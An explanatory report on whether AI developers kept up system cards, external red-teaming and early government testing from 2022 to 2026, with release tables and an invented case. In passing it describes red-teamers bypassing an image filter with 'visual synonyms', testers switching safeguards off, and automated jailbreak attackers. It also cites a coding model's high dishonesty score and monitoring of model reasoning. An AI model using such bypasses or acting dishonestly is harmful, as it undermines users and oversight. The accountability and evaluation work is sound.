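# Have AI developers kept their safety practices? System cards, external red-teaming and early government access since 2022

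## What are the three practices, and what did developers promise?

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2022, the leading developers have adopted three safety practices around the release of a new model. They publish a *system card*, a report on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. They allow *external red-teaming*, in which people outside the company attack and test the model. They also give government testers access to the model before the public can use it.

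All three practices began as norms that developers followed, and expected each other to follow, without a legal duty. From 2023 on, developers also included them in promises to governments. It is hard to tell whether they kept these promises, because the wording is loose and developers can cut back a practice a great deal before anyone can say that it has stopped.

### What a system card contains

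The system card descends from the *model card*, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* when most of them worked at Google. They wanted every released model to come with a record of one or two pages. Their main worry was unequal performance. Commercial face recognition had made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and the errors came to light only once the systems were in use. The template's nine sections therefore cover test results for each group and for combinations of groups, as well as basic facts such as who built the model, which uses they intended and which uses fall outside its purpose. Mitchell and colleagues also gave companies some discretion from the start, accepting that details of the training data might be impossible to provide and that no company had to reveal proprietary techniques.

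In March 2023 OpenAI published a much longer document, the GPT-4 system card, as an appendix to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI credited the model card as an inspiration but widened the subject from the model to the system around it, including usage rules, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The card covers twelve areas of risk, from confident falsehoods and privacy to cyberattacks, weapons and economic disruption. Much of it compares an early version of GPT-4 that had few safeguards with the launch version, to show how much of the early version's risky behavior remained. OpenAI also reported that its safety training had cut the tendency to answer requests for forbidden content by 82% compared with GPT-3.5, and that on a standard set of prompts GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

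OpenAI was fairly candid about the GPT-4 card's gaps, writing that the card was not comprehensive, that it had cherry-picked the examples, and that the safeguards remained brittle in some cases. The card left out GPT-4's ability to read images, which a separate card later covered. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also lists cards for the image generator DALL-E 3 and the models GPT-4o and o1.

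The developer picks the tests for a system card, runs most of them and writes up the results. Outside readers can't repeat tests run on early versions that are never released to the public. Outside testing exists partly to make up for these limits.

### What an external red-teamer does

In security work, a red team plays the attacker to find weak points before a real attacker does. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Ahmad and colleagues at the company describe the process. OpenAI decides which risks to probe and whom to recruit, chooses which version of the model the recruits will test, and gives them instructions and an interface. Each red-teamer then writes prompts to draw out harmful behaviour, saves each prompt with the model's output, assigns it to a category and rates how serious it is. OpenAI uses the findings to fix problems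 and create new automated tests.

In one of its examples, red-teamers of DALL-E got past the block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. In another, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without anyone intending it.

The choice of version affects how useful the findings are. Testing a version without its safeguards shows the raw capabilities, but the findings may be out of date by launch. Testing a nearly finished system shows roughly what the public will use. Testing after release is the most realistic, but any problems it finds have already reached the public.

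OpenAI began recruiting red-teamers for GPT-4 in August 2022, the month training ended and seven months before release. More than 50 experts took part, from fields such as chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that most of them had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the selection probably favoured the risks that concern academics and AI firms. OpenAI also publishes red-teamers' names, for instance in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

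The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran a different kind of outside test on GPT-4. It examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. ARC's testing team later became METR, now one of the main third-party evaluators, which are independent organisations that test models for developers. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024) gives a rough comparison: a red-teamer is typically a subject expert who improvises for about ten hours, while an evaluator brings a standard set of tests that may have taken some 10,000 hours to build. A company that reports "external testing" may mean either kind.

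Other developers took up the practice within about a year. METR's team also tested Anthropic's Claude 2 before its release in 2023, and Google started working with outside groups that year for its first Gemini model. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the groups were paid, had several weeks with a February 2024 version, and could turn the safety filters down or off, according to a passage from Google's technical report quoted in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post. Some worked full-time and others one to three days a week.

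### What a government tester receives

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The United States set up a counterpart inside NIST, the federal standards agency, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Both do much of what a private evaluator does, but they can also draw on the government's national security expertise, some of it secret.

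AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes what the institute needs from developers to test their models. It wants access to both the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch off the safeguards and train the model further on particular tasks. The reasoning is that a refusal hides a capability without removing it, and a determined attacker may get around the refusal. The institute also asks for the company's own test results, regular talks with the staff who know the model best, and protections such as a guarantee that the company will not log the institute's queries, because logs would reveal the tests.

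Which tests are possible also depends on the testing window, the time between a tester's first access and the release. AISI says quick automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting; manual work takes one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming or studies with human volunteers can take several weeks. To save time, AISI writes its experiments and even draft reports in advance.

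AISI's testing gives a company feedback that it can act on before launch. AISI judged the science too immature for a test result to certify that a model is safe. The list of what a tester needs is also AISI's own. None of the promises that companies made in 2023 and 2024 grants everything on it, and most do not go into such detail.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The earliest promise of government access came through the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, rather than directly from the developers. In June 2023 he announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes (UK government transcript, *PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). This wording left open whether access would come before release, because "priority access" could begin on release day.

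A month later, on 21 July, the White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, two of which bear directly on the practices here. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming that draws on independent experts and gives significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias. They also promised public reports, which should include the safety evaluations, significant limits on performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

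The eight commitments do not include giving governments access to models before release. The closest is a promise to work toward sharing information with them. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien note that the text does not specify whether outside experts get to test the version about to be released or only earlier ones, or how a bad red-teaming result should affect the decision to release. A company could therefore keep its red-teaming commitment without changing anything in response to the results.

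Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024. In October 2023 the G7 group of large economies issued a voluntary code of conduct with similar language on public reporting.

Government testing became a separate topic at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The closing session included ten countries, the European Union, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* reports that Sunak told the press that companies should not "mark their own homework" and called the result a "historic agreement".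 The chair's statement, which the government published as *Safety Testing* (2023), uses softer language. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, agreed that testing should happen before and after deployment, and expressed a "shared ambition", but no company committed to handing over a model.

A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British government nevertheless welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to allow testing before deployment. Stein-Perlman suspected that this claim was a mistake, since the session's text is "devoid of specific commitments". Companies may instead have given private assurances that nobody published. Either way, the public could not hold any company to them. By the time of the next summit, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited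 an April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers had yet to give the UK institute the access they had agreed to.

That summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the promise that the most companies signed. Its 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More joined by February 2025. AGORA, an online archive of policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The main new commitment was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each company's framework was to state which risks it would treat as intolerable and what it would do if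 a model came near them. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy the model. They also reaffirmed red-teaming and public reporting as current best practice.

The Seoul text, though, leaves companies a lot of discretion over outside involvement. They should consider results from independent evaluators and home governments "as appropriate". They should explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risk, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. They may also withhold information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the public benefit of sharing it. The company itself is the first to judge whether it is out of proportion.

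The clearest promise of government access came last, on 29 August 2024, when the US institute announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive access to major new models from both companies before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, and would work with its British partner to give feedback on possible safety improvements. This promise was the clearest because it named the recipient and the companies and specified access before release. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, and CAISI has since renegotiated them, as MeriTalk reported in 2026.

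### "Frontier", "significant", "major"

Each of these written promises applies only to some models, and the promises define those models differently. The White House text of July 2023 covers models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Read strictly, it does not require a report on a new model that is almost as strong as the best one already released, even if the new model is far more dangerous than anything that existed when the companies signed.

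The White House changed the clause for the September round. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version compares models with the most advanced one from the company making the promise. It therefore covers the April model if that model beats its maker's previous best. The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. None of the three versions specifies how to measure power or capability. All three can leave out the smaller, cheaper models that companies often sell alongside their best one, even though these smaller models may have many more users.

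Within that scope, the promises cover only some models. The White House commitment on red-teaming applies to "major public releases", the one on reports to "new significant model public releases", and the US memoranda to "major new models". Nobody defined "major" or "significant", so a developer can plausibly say that neither word covers a version whose number changes only after the decimal point, a research tool built on an existing model, or a "preview" open only to paying customers. Because both White House commitments are limited to public releases, they also don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is. This exclusion drew little attention in 2023.

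The promise on reports has no deadline either, so a card published two months after the model still technically complies. Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories against the commitments and found an average of 53%. They called the wording "often vague" and had to build 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score anyone. Journalists have faced the same problem. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card in 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) could say only that the model "almost certainly" fell within the scope of the White House commitments.

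Some of this vagueness was probably unavoidable in 2023, when nobody knew what the next models would look like or how to test them. But because the promises were vague, counting broken ones would judge developers too leniently, and it is better to look at what they actually do.

### A yardstick with five parts

Five questions apply to each practice. Does it happen at all (occurrence)? When does it happen, and how long do testers get (timing)? Which models does it include (coverage)? How much can testers see, and how much do readers learn (depth)? Who chooses the testers, pays them and decides what they may publish (independence)?

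*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed. It distinguishes three levels of access. In *black-box* testing, the tester can only send queries and read the output. *Grey-box* testing adds a limited view of the model's internals, and *white-box* testing gives a full view and the ability to train the model further. It makes sense to treat time separately from depth of access, because a tester with two days of white-box access may learn less than one with two months of black-box access. Independence is also separate, since outside experts can have deep access and plenty of time but still work on questions that the company chose, under a contract that lets it veto publication.

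An invented case shows how the parts come apart. A company called Larkspur releases its fourth model, a large step up from its third.

| Part | Larkspur 3 | Larkspur 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Card, outside red-teaming and government access | The same |
| Timing | Card on release day; testers had six weeks | Card three weeks after release; testers had five days |
| Coverage | Every version on sale | The flagship only, not the cheaper version that most customers use |
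| Depth | Testers could turn safeguards off; full results in the card | Safeguards stayed on; the card has conclusions without results |
| Independence | Testers published their own findings | The company paid one contractor and summarised the findings itself |

Larkspur can truthfully say that it published a system card, worked with outside red-teamers and gave the government early access. All three practices still occur, but the other four parts have all changed. A practice is *thinned* if, as here, the company still does it, but later, for fewer models, in less depth or with less independence. It is *kept* if the company does it as promised, and *dropped* if the company no longer does it.

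However, less testing does not always count as thinning. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and minimal information may be enough for a minor update. They reserve grey-box access for significant jumps in capability and white-box access for the largest ones. If Larkspur 4 had been a small revision of Larkspur 3, five days of testing with the safeguards on might have been reasonable.

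## Does every major model still come with a system card?

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the day it released the model. Critics have mostly judged later cards by whether they appeared on release day, although none of the promises made in 2023 and 2024 set a date. By that standard, the practice weakened in 2025, when OpenAI, Google and xAI all released important models with a late card or none. In 2026 OpenAI published cards for its flagship models on release day. By then the debate was mostly about upgraded modes and agents, which companies often do not count as new models.

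| Release | Date | Card | Explanation or scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 87 days later | Mainly about the speech feature, which arrived in late July |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 23 days later | Appeared when OpenAI opened the agent to cheaper plans |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 22 days later | Google called the release "experimental" |
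| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April 2025 | Same day | Short card, no technical report |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 42 days later | No explanation |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Same day | Separate biological tests for the Pro setting |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Same day | No card for Pro |
| Deep Think update (Google) | 12 February 2026 | None of its own | Google pointed to its tests of Gemini 3 Pro |
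| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Same day | Covers Thinking, not Pro |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Same day | Some separate results for Pro |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | Same day | Appendices for two more models and for agents came later |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | Same day | Covers both models |

### Late and missing cards up to 2025

Some system cards were also late before 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4o to the public in May 2024 and published its card 87 days later. Most of the card concerns the speech feature, which OpenAI first gave to a small group of paying users at the end of July, about a week before the card came out.

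OpenAI also released deep research, an agent that browses the web for several minutes at a time and writes up what it finds, before publishing its system card. Subscribers to the $200-a-month plan got the agent first. OpenAI published the card 23 days later, when it opened the agent to cheaper plans, and wrote that it had done its safety testing before the first launch. The delay still mattered, because customers had been using the agent for three weeks before OpenAI warned in the card that its models were close to being able to help novices produce known biological threats.

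GPT-4.1 never got a system card. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it wouldn't publish a separate one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This was defensible, since OpenAI released a stronger model, o3, with a full card two days later. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT in May, the company argued that it neither added new ways of interacting with the model nor surpassed o3. OpenAI also put some of the model's safety scores on a new web page. The White House commitments of July 2023 compare a new model with the industry's frontier, so they probably didn't require a report on GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at coding and following instructions, and OpenAI marketed it for building agents. Outsiders had less information than they'd had for GPT-4o about whether those gains also made the model easier to misuse.

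Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. It told TechCrunch that the model was "experimental" and that it would publish a card once the model became generally available, though people could use the model free of charge within days of the launch. A short card came on 16 April 2025 and a fuller one around the end of the month. The short card appeared three weeks after the public could first use the model and two months before general availability on 17 June, so whether it was late depends on which date counts as the release. Google's explanation does not fit Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been generally available since February and still had no card at the beginning of April.

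In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments with this release. They wanted the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul text does not really settle the matter, since it sets no deadline for reports.

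Critics that spring also complained about Meta's Llama 4, but for a different reason. Meta still published a model card when it released the models. However, the card includes few test results, and Meta did not publish a long technical report like the one for Llama 3.

xAI had the longest delay in publishing a system card in 2025. It presented Grok 4 in July as the most intelligent model in the world but published no card for six weeks. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it published no results until 20 August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, which suggests that they thought competitors should publish cards too. xAI had promised less than the others, since it signed the Seoul commitments but never the White House ones.

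xAI was late with its safety framework too. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts for the watchdog group the Midas Project that xAI's first draft, of February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and that the fuller version came in August, six months after the company's own deadline. In it xAI ruled out deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company's justification was that the rule did not apply to a model for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it works as an agent, as coding models do.

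The pace of releases in 2025 still allowed developers to publish system cards on time. Anthropic published cards on release day for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Claude 4 in May, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.

### Is a "Pro" setting a new model?

OpenAI sells several of its reasoning models in both an ordinary and a "Pro" version. Pro uses what OpenAI calls parallel test-time compute, which appears to mean running several lines of reasoning at once on the same underlying model and then picking the best. Pro takes longer and costs far more, but it often gives better answers to hard questions.

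When OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025, it did not publish a new system card. It referred readers to the o3 card, saying that o3-pro used the same underlying model. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI until 2024, objected that a system card, as its name implies, should cover more than the underlying model. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should say so.

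Two months later, OpenAI did say in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that the results for gpt-5-thinking were "strong proxies" for gpt-5-thinking-pro. It therefore did not repeat its tests of behaviour, such as whether the model refuses forbidden requests, in the Pro setting.

Later in the same card, however, OpenAI made an exception. It ran its biological tests on Pro because parallel computation can raise scores on some tests and because gpt-5-thinking was already near the threshold OpenAI calls High, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI did not need the extra tests, since it had decided to treat the model as High in either setting. Its decision to run them anyway is hard to reconcile with the simple argument made for o3-pro. Two systems that use the same underlying model can differ in capability, and by OpenAI's own reasoning the difference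 matters most when a model is close to a threshold.

Some arithmetic shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten. In ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A system that can recognise the right answer among the ten will therefore succeed about 65% of the time, while one that picks at random will succeed 10% of the time. Pro should fall somewhere in between, depending on how easy it is to tell good answers from bad ones in the subject.

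OpenAI's ordinary cybersecurity tests already account, to some extent, for a Pro version's ability to choose among several attempts. For the hacking challenges in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI used a measure called pass@12, which credits the model with a challenge if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A Pro version choosing among a similar number of attempts could hardly do better, even if it always picked the right one, so the plain model's results are a reasonable substitute in cybersecurity. This reasoning does not apply to tests that score a single answer.

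The dispute resumed with GPT-5.4. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published the same day, covers only the first. Two researchers objected that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several risky kinds of work, including biological research and running cyberattacks, and that OpenAI had released it without publishing any safety tests. They had first noticed the gap with GPT-5.2, when one of them ran a set of biology questions on Pro instead of Thinking by mistake. Pro did markedly better, and when they looked for a system card to check the result against, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had none. OpenAI had published its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* the day it released GPT-5.2 Pro, in December 2025. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro was then the best model for at least some sensitive biology tasks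 for about two months.

They later corrected part of the complaint after readers pointed them to OpenAI's statements about o3-pro and GPT-5. They added that the practice was older than they had realised, that others had criticised it before, and that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra systems around it. They had also never thought GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI hosts the model itself and its filters still protect it. They still recommended that a small independent team quickly test such releases after launch.

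The corrected complaint is narrower but still fair. For GPT-5, OpenAI explained when it would test the Pro version separately, and it ran separate biology tests on it. It published no separate test results for GPT-5.4 Pro, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had run tests without publishing the results or had decided the tests were unnecessary.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI stated the rule at the front of its next card, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The company writes that it generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, but tests Pro separately where that setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. The card also includes a few results that show how good a proxy GPT-5.5 is.

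OpenAI reports results from a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down. A consensus of experts scores 80% on it. GPT-5.5 scored below that when OpenAI excluded the questions the model had refused, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. OpenAI reports Pro's score in the text but not in the chart.

The other is a test of general biochemistry, on which GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 30.97%. GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. Pro's gain over the older model was 8.29 percentage points, about six times that of the plain version. OpenAI had decided beforehand that a jump of 30% would call for further investigation. It measures the jump in percentage points, so Pro is far below the limit. As a proportion of the older score, though, Pro's gain is about 27%, which is close to the limit. The table also has no figure for GPT-5.4 Pro, so a reader cannot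 tell how much of the gain came from the new model and how much from the Pro setting.

Neither result shows that GPT-5.5 Pro was dangerous, and OpenAI already applied its High safeguards for biology to both versions. Its cybersecurity testing of GPT-5.5 went further than a test of Pro would have. To rule out the next level up, Critical, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a large computing budget and a checker that verified its progress in stages, and the model still produced no working exploit of critical severity against the hardened software in the test. Using GPT-5.5 as a proxy for Pro therefore looks generally sound for refusals and for tests that already allow many attempts, but in biology one version can score above an expert benchmark and the other below it.

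### Google's Deep Think update

Google had a similar dispute in February 2026 over Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini works longer on hard problems. On 12 February Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

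The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's existing evaluations applied. After a further question, the spokesperson said Google had also run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, so the public had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's tests.

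That inference is plausible but unproven. The timing and the size of the jump fit it, but extra computation can also raise puzzle scores a great deal, and the spokesperson had named Gemini 3 Pro as the underlying model. The case against Google holds either way, because the trigger in its framework is a material increase in performance, whatever the cause, and a rise from 31.1% to 84.6% is hard to call immaterial. Google's second answer suggests it may have kept its promise to evaluate the system, but it published no results with the update, so readers had only the spokesperson's word for what the tests had found.

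### Agents built on documented models

An agent adds more to the underlying model than a Pro setting does: tools, memory, permission to act on websites or files, and rules about when to ask the user. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a summary of the latest AI Agent Index, developers had published agent-specific system cards for only four of 30 leading agents by the end of 2025. The four were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from frontier developers.

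The researchers looked for 45 items of information about each of the 30 agents in public sources and correspondence with the developers. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no third-party testing data for 23. They judged that 13 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. Browser agents, which can click, fill in forms and buy things for a user, had the largest gaps, with 64% of safety-related items missing, compared with 43% for chat agents. Only one of the five Chinese agents in the index had any published safety framework or compliance standard.

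Leon Staufer, who led the update, argues that many developers address safety by referring to the underlying language model, even though planning, tools and memory produce some of the behaviour that matters most. Brundage objected to the missing system card for o3-pro on similar grounds.

The index is weaker evidence of broken promises. It includes agents from any developer worth more than $1 billion, and many of these companies signed no commitments in 2023 or 2024. Outside China, almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, whose makers publish cards for the models. "Four of 30" therefore shows how far the practice extends to the products people use, but it is weak evidence of whether frontier developers have abandoned it.

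### OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised to publish the results of its safety, security and alignment testing in a system card at launch, and it did so. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) is dated 3 September, the day of the release. Business customers and subscribers to the more expensive plans began to receive the model a day later (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*), so they could read the card before using the model.

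OpenAI also documented its smaller releases that autumn, which is in some ways stronger evidence that it has kept the practice, since it might once have thought such releases didn't need a card. On 22 September it added an appendix to the Astra card for two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later another for "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. When it updated Sol and Luna in October, it published a separate document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), even though the models kept their names. It released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October with the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucinations and alignment. Four days later it published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for a life sciences model. OpenAI's web page for such reports, *Deployment safety*, also lists recent cards for GPT-6 Cyber,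 an image generator and a live model.

In April 2025 OpenAI declined to write a system card for GPT-4.1 because other models were stronger. Eighteen months later it was publishing cards for point releases and for revisions that didn't get a new version number.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same date. The card assesses the two models separately where they differ. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the card showing that OpenAI placed both models at its Critical level for cybersecurity and its High level for biology and chemistry, but only Astra at High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

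A card's date has also become a less exact measure, because OpenAI now revises its cards after publication. Within three weeks of the Astra launch, it had clarified the section on alignment and corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. In April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5's release, it added a section to that model's card on whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. Such revisions are better than leaving a card as it was, but they mean that a card can be published on time while an important part of it comes late.

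All of this is one company's record, so it doesn't show what Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Amazon or the Chinese developers did in the same months.

### Missed dates and narrow definitions

The developers of GPT-4o, deep research and Grok 4 accepted that these products should have system cards, but published them after people had begun to use the products. This broke with the custom of publishing on release day, though not with any written deadline. For GPT-4.1, the Pro models and the Deep Think update, the dispute is over which releases need their own report. In each case the company held that the release did not need one because it was not at the frontier, was a setting, or ran on a model that the company had already tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro belongs in both groups, because Google justified the delay by not counting an "experimental" model as fully released.

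Readers eventually got the results for Grok 4, but they may never get them for GPT-5.4 Pro, because by OpenAI's reasoning nothing is missing. A fixed deadline would address delays like Grok 4's but would do little in cases like GPT-5.4 Pro, which need a rule about how large a change in performance requires a new report. OpenAI and Google have roughly similar rules for testing, but each company decides for itself when a change is "material".

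## Do system cards tell readers more or less than they did?

OpenAI's system cards now contain much more about dangerous capabilities, safeguards and misbehaviour by the model itself than the GPT-4 card did, but less about some of the wider effects on society and almost nothing about training data. Anthropic's and Google's cards differ from OpenAI's in length and detail, but outsiders cannot reproduce some of the most important results in any of them.

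### OpenAI's cards from GPT-4 to GPT-6

The GPT-4 card covered twelve areas of risk, including privacy and economic disruption. Neither of those two has a section in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the models Sol, Terra and Luna in July. More than half of that card deals with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement and safeguards against misuse. Another 17 pages cover alignment, roughly whether the model does what its developer and users intend. Bias, the main worry behind the original model card, takes up less than a page.

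In exchange, readers get clearer verdicts. OpenAI had no capability thresholds when it released GPT-4, but it now rates each flagship model against its High and Critical levels. It treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but not for self-improvement. Eight weeks later it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, which it defines as the ability to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The definition has no numerical cutoff, so OpenAI still has to judge which test results meet it.

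The GPT-5.6 card also describes a forecasting method that had no equivalent in 2023. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used automatic labels to count the replies that broke its content rules. It forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would count as harassment, and that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. To estimate the method's error, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with that model's real record. The median error was a factor of 1.2. Such forecasts are valuable because they can be checked against real use, but OpenAI did not check the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 card, explaining that it had since changed the method too much for a fair comparison.

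Comparing cards is difficult for a similar reason. OpenAI retires tests once its models get nearly everything right, and it warns that scores from earlier cards generally can't be compared with new ones because its policies, test questions and grading keep changing. These are sensible practices, but none of the GPT-5.6 card's tests of forbidden content continues the figures OpenAI gave for GPT-4, so readers can't tell from the cards how much safer the models have become since 2023.

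Even a comparison within one card can mislead. For one test of Astra, automated attackers wrote prompts designed to break earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of these prompts than Astra did, which OpenAI says is to be expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes Astra's score more believable, but the comparison is still unfair to the older models.

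OpenAI disclosed less about training data in the Astra card than it had in the GPT-5.6 card. For GPT-5.6, it named three broad sources: public information on the internet, material from partners, and contributions from users, trainers and researchers. It also mentioned classifiers that help keep out harmful material. For Astra, it wrote one sentence about "diverse datasets" and a filtering process that reduces personal information.

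On the other hand, the Astra card has a section on the model's use inside OpenAI, which the GPT-5.6 card lacked. OpenAI describes encrypting saved versions of the model, monitoring all of its work with tools, and delaying internal use until the model had gone through alignment tests. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, but they did not promise to publish how they did so or how they used their models internally.

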